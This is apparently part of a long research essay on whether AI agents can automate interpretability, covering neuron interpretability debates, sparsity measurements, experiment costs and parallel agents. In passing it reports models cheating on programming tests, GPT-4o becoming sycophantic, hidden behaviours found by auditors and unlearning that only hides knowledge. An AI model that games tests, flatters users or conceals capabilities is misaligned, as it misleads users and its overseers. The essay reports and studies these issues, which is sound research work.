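An AI might still have an advantage in studying itself. One experiment tested this by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training. Li and colleagues had found a self-knowledge advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, so the question remains open.

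### Would tools made for agents do better?

Optimists can reply that today's tools were designed for people to read. A researcher can skim a page of feature descriptions and ignore the junk, but the same page may overwhelm or distract an agent. In AuditBench, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues found raw white-box output too long and noisy for agents and had to filter it in several stages. Even then, agents failed to follow up on useful evidence. When a model was cheating on programming tests, the SAE displayed features about competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles. They handled some black-box tools just as badly until the researchers automated the prompting. Researchers have begun to evolve tools for agents to read, as in *Agentic-imodels*.

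Better tools can also extract more from a model's internals. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that on a task about backtracking, their oracle matched a black-box baseline when given activations from about 20 tokens and beat it when given activations from 50.

But presentation can't be the whole problem. Anthropic's tool already produces plain English, and Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, without any gain. Making the output easier to read won't help if it doesn't contain the cause of a behaviour. RelP's results in Pando suggest that agents need tools that track how a model uses information. Nobody in these studies tried gradient methods on naturally occurring behaviour, which would be an obvious next test.

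### Who can look inside the strongest models

Customers of a closed model receive its text but not its activations. The developer's staff can run any of these experiments on the model. Outside evaluators can too, but only if the developer invites them, and on its terms. Everyone else has to use open-weight models, which anyone can download but which are some months behind the best closed ones.

Apart from Anthropic's own study, all the comparisons above used open-weight models as subjects, most of them small. The investigating agents were often much stronger closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 studying Gemma-3-27B. An agent inspecting a frontier model wouldn't be that much stronger than its subject.

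Access to the weights may not be enough either. Anthropic's staff could make sense of the Russian replies only after searching the training data, which most developers keep private even when they publish a model. Exceptions include OLMo2-1B, the main model that Szablewski and colleagues used. The companies that own the strongest closed models decide how many AI agents may study their internals and which questions those agents work on.

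## Are the insides of large models simple enough for AI agents to explain?

An agent with full access to a model still has to decide which parts to examine. Neurons are the obvious choice, because every model has a fixed set of them and an agent can read, ablate or steer any one without preparation. If most neurons have one clear function, an agent can study them one by one with existing experiments. But if concepts are mixed together across many neurons, someone first has to invent a way to separate them. There is little evidence that AI can invent such methods, so today's agents can explain much more of a model if its neurons have clear functions.

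### The case that concepts are tangled

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would explain this as a way of saving space, since features that rarely appear together can share neurons with little interference.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and must store three features, A, B and C. It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

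A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2).

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the totals for A, B and C are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the later layer detects only A. If A and B are both present, each gives a total of only 1/2, and if all three are present, their contributions to the activations cancel out. The scheme works well when the features seldom occur together.

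The neurons would be baffling if examined one at a time, because the first neuron's activation changes for all three features, which may have nothing in common. Rotating the three directions together by any angle would mix the features differently and work just as well, so the mixture in each neuron is arbitrary. Larger layers can fit even more features per neuron, because the number of directions that barely interfere grows much faster than the number of neurons. Researchers have trained tiny networks that store rare features this way, but there is disagreement about how much large models do the same.

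If superposition is common, an agent that reads a neuron's top examples is reading a more or less random selection of the model's concepts. SAEs are meant to separate the features, but they do so imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model gets when one of the best SAEs of the time is inserted into a single layer. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed true, though the conversion into computing power is hard to do well. Studying a circuit of SAE features can mean inserting SAEs at several layers, which may do more damage. An agent that relies on SAEs is therefore studying an approximation that leaves out part of what the model does. This may be one reason SAE features helped agents so little in Pando.

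### Cammarata's rereading

Nick Cammarata helped to establish the view that networks are tangled through his work at OpenAI and with Chris Olah on InceptionV1. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued that they had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's account, the essay argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. On this view, the neuron seemed to detect two separate things because people sorted its examples by object instead of by shape.

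Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that he and Olah had used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. In 2019 they took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

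Retraining the model produced stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had a neuron for each kind. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room, which would have made the smallest versions the hardest to interpret. These results are good evidence about one family of image models, although Cammarata judged what counted as interpretable.

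Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new functions from existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An agent that saw only the finished neuron might report two unrelated functions, but if it also had copies of the model saved during training, it could see one develop from the other. If superposition were the cause, the saved copies would show no such development.

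Cammarata's headline figures count neuron poles. In many current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron adds

activation × w

to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of numbers belonging to that neuron. A positive activation therefore pushes the model's predictions one way and a negative activation pushes them the opposite way. A neuron pole is one of these two signs, and each pole can have its own job. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

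### Can agents label the neurons?

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Part of the gap between that figure and the Qwen audit's 90% is there because the two projects measured different things. OpenAI graded each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations, while the Qwen audit counted how many jobs each pole has. A neuron could have a single job and still do badly on OpenAI's test if the explanation was vague or the strength of the neuron's activations was hard to predict. The models and tools had also changed, and Cammarata thinks both improved.

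Cammarata warns against reading too much into the 90%, because it depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the Titanic but also weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also sometimes found extra jobs that weren't there, because it looked only at the text before a word. It missed that the Titanic neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. When Cammarata looked closely at small samples of strong activations, about 97% of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures.

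Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a firmer test in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by having research agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them in plain language. They traced what makes each neuron fire and how later neurons use its output, and grouped these uses into "modes". One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

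They then checked whether the agents' descriptions predict anything:

- A judge model that read only the description could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Where the neuron fires strongly, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating it, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
- From the descriptions, a model wrote text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

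The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because random text is easy to rule out. "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would. The repair test is harder, since the description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The writing test shows that the descriptions work on text the agents hadn't seen. All three tests favour strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. They also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

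Agents that label neurons can also find patterns where none exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found "social emotion" in a dead fish. The paper cites reports that SAEs and several other interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. An agent asked to describe a neuron will usually give a description, so a high share of labelled neurons is little evidence that the agent has explained the network unless the same procedure fails on a network with random weights. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

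### How many neurons does a prediction use?

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an agent would struggle to explain a prediction that depended on all of them. Tigges and colleagues therefore measured how many neurons could be removed from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without making its predictions much worse. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and set the others to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

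Bushnaq's point about SAEs applies to this rise in loss too. When a model is already good, even a small rise can undo a large amount of training. The test also left out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule once that group is counted. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping only 12% of them is enough to hold the rise within 2.9%.

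inneratom-ai then turned the test round. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, the study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four dense families. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token is

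36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20

times as high. The same thing happened in the other families, though to very different degrees.

| Dense family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
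| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the model. A hundredfold increase in Gemma 3's size brought a twentyfold increase in the neurons needed, but an agent would still have to deal with 286,000 neurons to account for nearly everything behind one word from the largest Gemma 3. Most questions need far fewer, because an agent usually wants to explain one behaviour and can ignore neurons that don't affect it. inneratom-ai credits the research lab Transluce with showing, in November 2025, that circuits made of neurons can be small and still reproduce what the model does.

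The study also gives reason to doubt that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. Each neuron's strongest activations fall on unusually few different tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends to it. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not be true of the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

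The study counts how many neurons a model needs, not how many jobs each neuron has, so despite its title, it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% claim. A test of that claim was still to come when inneratom-ai posted these results on November 28, 2026.

### Do the labels explain behaviour?

A neuron's label usually describes what makes it fire, which can differ from what it does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's predictions when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John". Someone who saw only the inputs, hacking and the Bible, would call the neuron polysemantic, even though it adds the same name in both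 cases.

Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore looked at what neurons contribute to the output, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so an agent doesn't have to learn a separate encoding for each layer. Facts were more complicated, because making the model get one wrong usually took changes to many neurons, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An agent could interpret each neuron but would still have to combine many of these interpretations to explain how the model recalls one fact.

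The main critics of Cammarata's essay doubt that readable neurons amount to an understanding of the model. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure is best read as a judgement, because researchers have no agreed way to measure such a percentage. It is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two figures are about different things. For example, an agent could correctly label a neuron "Colorado" and still not know why the model mentioned Colorado in an answer about tax.

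Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. The companion paper, published three weeks later, added measurements, which weakened the first complaint but not the second. The year before, Potts had argued in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them. But Potts also thought that interpretability hadn't come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, for example, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause or a fix.

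Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata replied by conceding that some people had taken the claims too far, that the good news has limits and is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The last point is important because agents that study neurons one by one would miss anything that only a combination represents.

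Practical tests suggest that neurons are already useful, though not clearly better than existing tools. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons for safety tasks. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A developer can easily make this comparison, but an outsider often has only the fine-tuned model.

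In the same work, looking inside models revealed something that a simple test of behaviour would miss. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how they do this.

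### Do the findings hold in frontier models?

Everything measured so far comes from models with public weights. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, but the companion paper's sparsity figures all come from one model with 35 billion weights, and inneratom-ai's study included no model larger than that. The strongest closed models may be built differently. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work and expected at least some of it to carry over, but noted that nobody outside the labs can tell how well it works on their secret architectures.

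The same critic, testingthewaters, also worried that the results depend on the text researchers use, a problem that applies to open models too. A neuron may be easy to read on ordinary web pages but behave differently on the inputs that matter most for safety. The critic would like to see tests on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), system prompts, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Under the proposed standard, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The three internal tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested all failed a similar standard, but their study didn't include neuron descriptions.

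Developers could run these tests on their own models, and OpenAI has shown some interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The sparsity test needs only the model and some text. Labelling is a much bigger job because each description requires its own experiments. Even the largest Gemma 3, which is much smaller than Kimi K3, has about 1.3 million neurons and so about 2.7 million poles.

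## How cheap and fast are interpretability experiments?

Labelling the 2.7 million neuron poles in the largest Gemma 3 is practical only if each experiment costs very little. An experiment can have up to five costs, which grow at different rates as the model under study gets larger.

| Cost | What it pays for | How it grows with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Running the target | Computing activations and outputs, with or without an intervention | In proportion to the number of weights that each token uses |
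| Running the agent | The tokens that the agent reads and writes | Little for one component, but larger targets have more components |
| Storing activations | Disk space | With the length of the residual stream and the number of layers saved |
| Training a helper network | An SAE or a similar tool | With the length of the residual stream, the number of features and the number of layers |
| Human review | People's time | Little for one result, but larger targets produce more results |

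### A single intervention on a small model

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so it needs about 250 million operations per token. Suppose that an agent patches each of its 144 attention heads in turn, on 1,000 sentences of 15 tokens:

144 × 1,000 × 15 × 250 million ≈ 540 trillion operations.

A data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, can do this in about five seconds, which costs less than a cent at a rental price of a few dollars an hour. The 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 needs about 220 times as many operations per token and has about 14 times as many heads, so the same job would take one GPU several hours.

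In experiments on small models, running the AI agent usually costs more than running the intervention. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) measured the time and cost of an agent that explains SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models. The agent writes test prompts, runs them through the model and revises its explanation four times. With GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheap OpenAI model, this took just under three minutes and cost $0.006 per feature. Writing a label in one pass, with no tests, took seven seconds and cost $0.0002. The paper projects a cost of $0.12 per feature with the much stronger GPT-5.4, but the same projection gives only a third of the measured cost for GPT-4o-mini, so the true figure may be closer to $0.40.

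The same system searched a small code-writing model for neurons that respond to particular kinds of Python syntax. In under two minutes, it found two of the four neurons that people had identified by hand in about a day. The system's task was easier because it started with examples already sorted by type of syntax, and because the people also worked out how the neurons work together to close a quotation.

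Longer investigations cost more. The agent-run search in Pando, for example, cost about $600. Goodfire sells a research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that this pays for five to ten autonomous experiments a week. That is about $23 to $46 per experiment. Balsam added that Goodfire makes little money at this price, partly because long experiments use many tokens.

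### Labelling every component

Labelling features in one pass has been cheap for years. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that labelling a million SAE features with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200. The costs in *Semantic Regexes* (2025) work out to about the same with GPT-4o-mini, and about $3,000 per million features with the stronger GPT-4o. These are historical prices, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

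Checking the labels costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, again at 2024 prices:

| Scoring method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: does this passage activate the feature? | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

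Simulation comes from OpenAI's 2023 neuron project. The cheaper version needs the scoring model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the best closed models didn't share. At these rates, scoring all 307,200 of OpenAI's neurons would cost between $11,000 and $670,000. Even detection with Llama costs almost 30 times as much as writing the label. Using a small text-matching model to compare the label with each passage costs only $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores correlated much less with human ratings (0.32, against 0.59 for detection).

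An agent that designs its own experiments is dearer still. The one in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, so a million components would need about 14 million calls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If each call returns 1,000 tokens of results and the agent writes 300 tokens, then

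cost per call = 1,000 × $8/1,000,000 + 300 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.02,

and 14 million calls cost $280,000.

That leaves out rereading. As Oz, in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, explains, an agent's software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If the agent makes its 14 calls one at a time, it rereads

1,300 × (1 + 2 + … + 13) = 118,300 tokens

per component. At the full price, rereading would raise the total to about $1.2 million. But Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text that it has kept in a cache, which brings the total down to about $300,000, plus the charge for putting text into the cache. Long transcripts remain a problem, because doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the rereading.

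If the agent closely studied only one component in a hundred, the cost would fall to about $3,000. One-pass labels for all million components, to help the agent choose which to study, would add between $200 and $3,000 at the older prices. A vague label could hide a component that matters, which is why Leike wants both fine detail and full coverage.

It isn't clear that close study by an agent is worth the extra money. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a one-pass system given a fixed set of experimental results matched published explanations about as well as the agent did. One-pass work can also use Anthropic's batch service, which halved the token price for the previous generation of Claude models. Batches would be slow for an agent that has to see each result before choosing the next experiment.

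Human review can easily cost more than all of this. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 closely studied components, the review would take more than 800 hours, and the wages would far exceed the agent's $3,000. Paulo and colleagues built their system to label millions of features, but human raters judged only 81 of the labels.

### Training sparse autoencoders across a model

A university group can afford to train a single SAE for a small model. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for one layer of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training SAEs can take far more computing than running the model they are meant to interpret. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies an image generator, producing the images and collecting the activations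 took about 11 GPU-hours, and training all the SAEs took about 672.

Covering a whole model is a much larger project. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion weights. Only the two smaller models got SAEs at every layer. The work used more than 20% of the computing that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship model of 2020. Google DeepMind (2024) also put it at about 15% of the computing that trained Gemma 2 9B.

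Storage was a large cost too. The space needed for one layer is

number of tokens × length of the residual stream × bytes per number.

Storing one activation vector of 3,584 numbers, at 4 bytes each, for each of 8 billion tokens of Gemma 2 9B takes about 115 terabytes. Gemma Scope saved roughly 22,000 terabytes in total. Lieberum and colleagues still found it at least ten times cheaper to store activations for 10 to 100 days than to generate them again once. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion weights and needed about 110,000 terabytes.

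Tools that follow a computation across layers are harder to scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a tool needs a set of weights for every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers quadruples its size. Better software kept the computing required roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the team trained tools spanning all layers only for the two smallest models.

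Researchers could avoid much of this expense if Cammarata is right that neurons are understandable as they are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used 1,000 to 1,200 hours on Nvidia's newer H200 chips, mostly to train transcoders (relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer computes) and to save activations for testing. It argues that many of the resulting features are "neurons in disguise". If so, researchers could have had those features without training anything.

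### Cheap tests and false positives

When tests take little time and compute, researchers run more of them, and more of the results are wrong. Suppose an agent checks a million components for a link to deception, and 1% have one. The test detects 80% of the real links but also reports a link in 5% of the other components. The agent will report 8,000 real links and 49,500 false ones, so 86% of its findings will be wrong.

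Statisticians have standard corrections for this, which can remove flukes but don't test whether an explanation is right. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used one that limits the expected share of false findings when their system searched for features specific to a family of languages, such as the Slavic ones. The search still returned 8,353 candidates, of which a language model acting as judge kept 69. Most of the rejected features probably did respond differently to those languages, since they had passed a strict test, but the judge didn't find them specific or relevant enough.

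Trying several explanations and keeping the best one causes a similar problem. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation beat the original for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the revisions, and for 83% when Claude 4 Sonnet did. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good, a revision would still come first about 80% of the time, so these figures are little evidence that the extra model calls improved the explanations.

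Automated scores don't reliably catch bad explanations either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that explanations of a random network can score about as well as explanations of a trained one. But labeling is cheap enough that teams can afford to check for this. A team that can label a million neurons for $200 can spend another $200 labeling a copy of the network with random weights, and can retest its best findings on new text. The random-network control costs far more for SAEs, because the team also has to train new SAEs on the random network.

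### What stays cheap on a frontier model

Most published agent experiments use small models. For example, the six tasks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* use models with about 100 million to 7 billion weights. Studying a frontier model costs much more, since it may need several GPUs just to run. Those GPUs can sit idle while the agent thinks, unless many agents share them.

The best reply is that nobody has to train a new frontier model to study an existing one, whereas many capabilities experiments involve training. Running a model takes about a third as much computing per token as training it, so

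computing to collect activations / computing to train the model ≈ tokens read / (3 × tokens in training).

Collecting activations can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train a model, even a very large one, because both grow in proportion to the model's size. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, over 3 billion tokens. Kimi K2's initial training used about 15.5 trillion tokens, and training takes about three times as much computing per token, so the collection took roughly 1/15,000 as much computing. The job ran overnight on 80 GPUs, using about 480 GPU-hours, and produced 33 terabytes of data. Goodfire had to modify the software that serves the model, and estimates that a simpler approach would have taken close to a week on the same hardware.

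This reply doesn't cover the computing needed for helper networks such as SAEs. By the same formula, running Gemma 2 9B over the text for Gemma Scope should have taken well under 1% of the computing that trained the model, so most of the 15% presumably went on the SAEs. A developer could train far fewer SAEs, as Goodfire did when it trained one for Kimi K2 Thinking, but would then see only part of the model.

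Intervening on a few chosen components and labelling components in one pass are both cheap, even on very large models, once the model is running. Close study of a million components costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a frontier developer can easily afford and most university groups can't. Full sets of SAEs for the largest models and expert review of every result are expensive for anyone. Time is also a constraint, since a single agent spending three minutes per component would need more than five years to get through a million.

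## Can the work be split among many AI instances?

A thousand agents working in parallel could study those million components in just over two days. A network has a ready-made list of parts to study: its attention heads, its neurons, and the features of any SAE trained on it. A developer can assign each part to a separate AI instance (a running copy of a model with its own conversation) and start more instances whenever it wants more researchers. Goodfire's *you and your research agent* predicts that using more computing power will soon make models predictably more interpretable, with agents likely to play a major role.

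*automating interpretability with agents 2* describes how one agent studies a single SAE feature. The agent collects passages that activate the feature strongly and weakly, looks at which output tokens the feature promotes, and forms a hypothesis. It then writes examples that should and shouldn't activate the feature, steers the model to check the effect, scores its explanation and refines it. It needs no information about other features, so no agent has to wait for another. The work costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Studying 10,000 features would therefore cost $3,900 to $17,000, and running the agents in parallel would save time without changing that total.

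### From a list of parts to one account

The circuit-analysis agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* shows how the early steps fit together. A researcher chooses a task, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John, and supplies 20 prompts and a list of the components involved. A separate run of Claude Opus 4.1 then studies each component. In every round, it reads the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses to explain them, and picks the next experiments. Each run takes 4.5 rounds on average. Claude then reads the descriptions of all the components and groups those that seem to do the same job, without running new experiments.

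The system produces a set of labelled groups. To explain the behaviour, someone still has to work out how the groups pass information from the prompt to the answer, and check that account. A full project would look roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | What can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Measure which components affect the behaviour | The measurements |
| Study | One agent investigates each component | All the studies |
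| Group | Merge components that do the same job | Little, since this needs most of the descriptions |
| Test | Ablate or patch a whole group and compare the effect with the prediction | Tests of different groups |
| Assemble | Explain how the groups produce the answer, and predict new cases | Little, since this needs the test results |
| Revise | Go back to whichever step a failed prediction casts doubt on | Depends on the step |

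Each step has to wait for the one before it. The experiments within the study step are also sequential, because an agent can't choose its second experiment until it has seen the result of the first. The six circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* contained between 8 and 64 attention heads, so about 64 instances, one per head, would have been enough for the largest.

### How far extra instances help

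Suppose that a project covers 10,000 components, that each study takes an hour, and that grouping, testing and one revision take ten hours in sequence. With N instances, up to 10,000,

total hours = 10,000 / N + 10.

| Instances | Hours of component studies | Total hours | Speedup over one instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,010 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 110 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | about 500 |
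| 10,000 | 1 | 11 | 910 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 11 | 910 |

One instance would need almost 14 months. A thousand instances would cut this to 20 hours, but ten thousand would only cut it to 11, and any beyond that would have nothing to do. Even if every study were instantaneous, the project would still take ten hours, because grouping, testing and revision take that long. Halving the time for those steps would save five hours.

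The project could easily take longer than eleven hours. If one difficult component takes five hours to study and grouping can't start until it's done, the total rises to 15. Three more revisions of the account, at four hours each, would add another twelve. A team could save some time by starting to group the components once most of them have been described. But if people do the grouping and revision and take two weeks, the project still takes two weeks, even if 10,000 instances finish their part in an hour. The account of head 10.7 needed one major revision, which came a year after the first version.

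Even a 910-fold speedup would be more than enough to support the weak conclusion, that AI will do much of today's interpretability work early. The calculation matters more for the strong conclusion, about fully understanding models, because that probably takes many revisions.

Several agents could also share the later steps. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord of how well agents work together as a swarm. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, which means it could finish in about half the time. In general, a swarm of n agents is worth

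n^λ

times as much work by one agent, with λ between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. Ten agents are therefore worth about three to five. If this held for grouping, testing and revision, ten agents could cut the ten hours to between two and three and a half. A thousand agents would be worth only about 30 to 125. Ord's analysis wasn't about interpretability, though, and a strict chain, in which each experiment depends on the last result, might gain less.

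Some interpretability projects consist mostly of steps that must be done in order. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, proposes an agent that repairs a model after a user corrects it. The agent turns the correction into a hypothesis about what went wrong inside the model, finds the components responsible, tries several ways of editing them, and makes the best edit permanent. Only the trials of different edits run in parallel. If a developer urgently wants to know why a model behaved strangely in one case, a thousand instances may be little faster than ten.

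### What agents miss by working alone

The pipeline assumes that an agent can learn what a component does by studying it on its own. This assumption fails when components back each other up. Suppose heads A and B can both copy the right name, and each compensates when the other is removed. An agent that ablates only A sees no change and reports that A doesn't matter, and another agent that ablates only B reports the same about B. Both experiments are sound, but an account assembled from the reports would leave out the two heads that produce the answer. GPT-2 behaves somewhat like this when researchers ablate its name mover heads.

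A second round of agents could study interactions, for instance by ablating components in pairs. The trouble is the number of pairs:

pairs among n components = n(n − 1) / 2.

The 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit form 325 pairs, which is manageable. The 10,000 components in the example above form about 50 million pairs, which would cost almost $20 million to study at $0.39 each. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needs for a typical token form about 41 billion pairs. There are even more three-way interactions. Agents would therefore have to use the first round's findings to choose which interactions to study.

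Tigges and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their study of each neuron includes its interactions with the neurons before and after it. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is among its highest or lowest 3%, so an agent can focus on a small part of the data.

A component's role can also change with the input. Earlier work had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token before the current one. When the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, *Pitfalls* checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that saw only the original task might have kept the label, and every later agent in the pipeline would have relied on it.

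The problem gets worse when the model under study is an agent. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) looks at agents that hallucinate elements of web pages, and points out that their failures emerge and compound over many steps. The computation behind one failure may be spread over different components, positions in the text and moments. Dividing the heads and neurons among instances wouldn't be enough, since the cause might be something the model wrote to itself twenty steps earlier.

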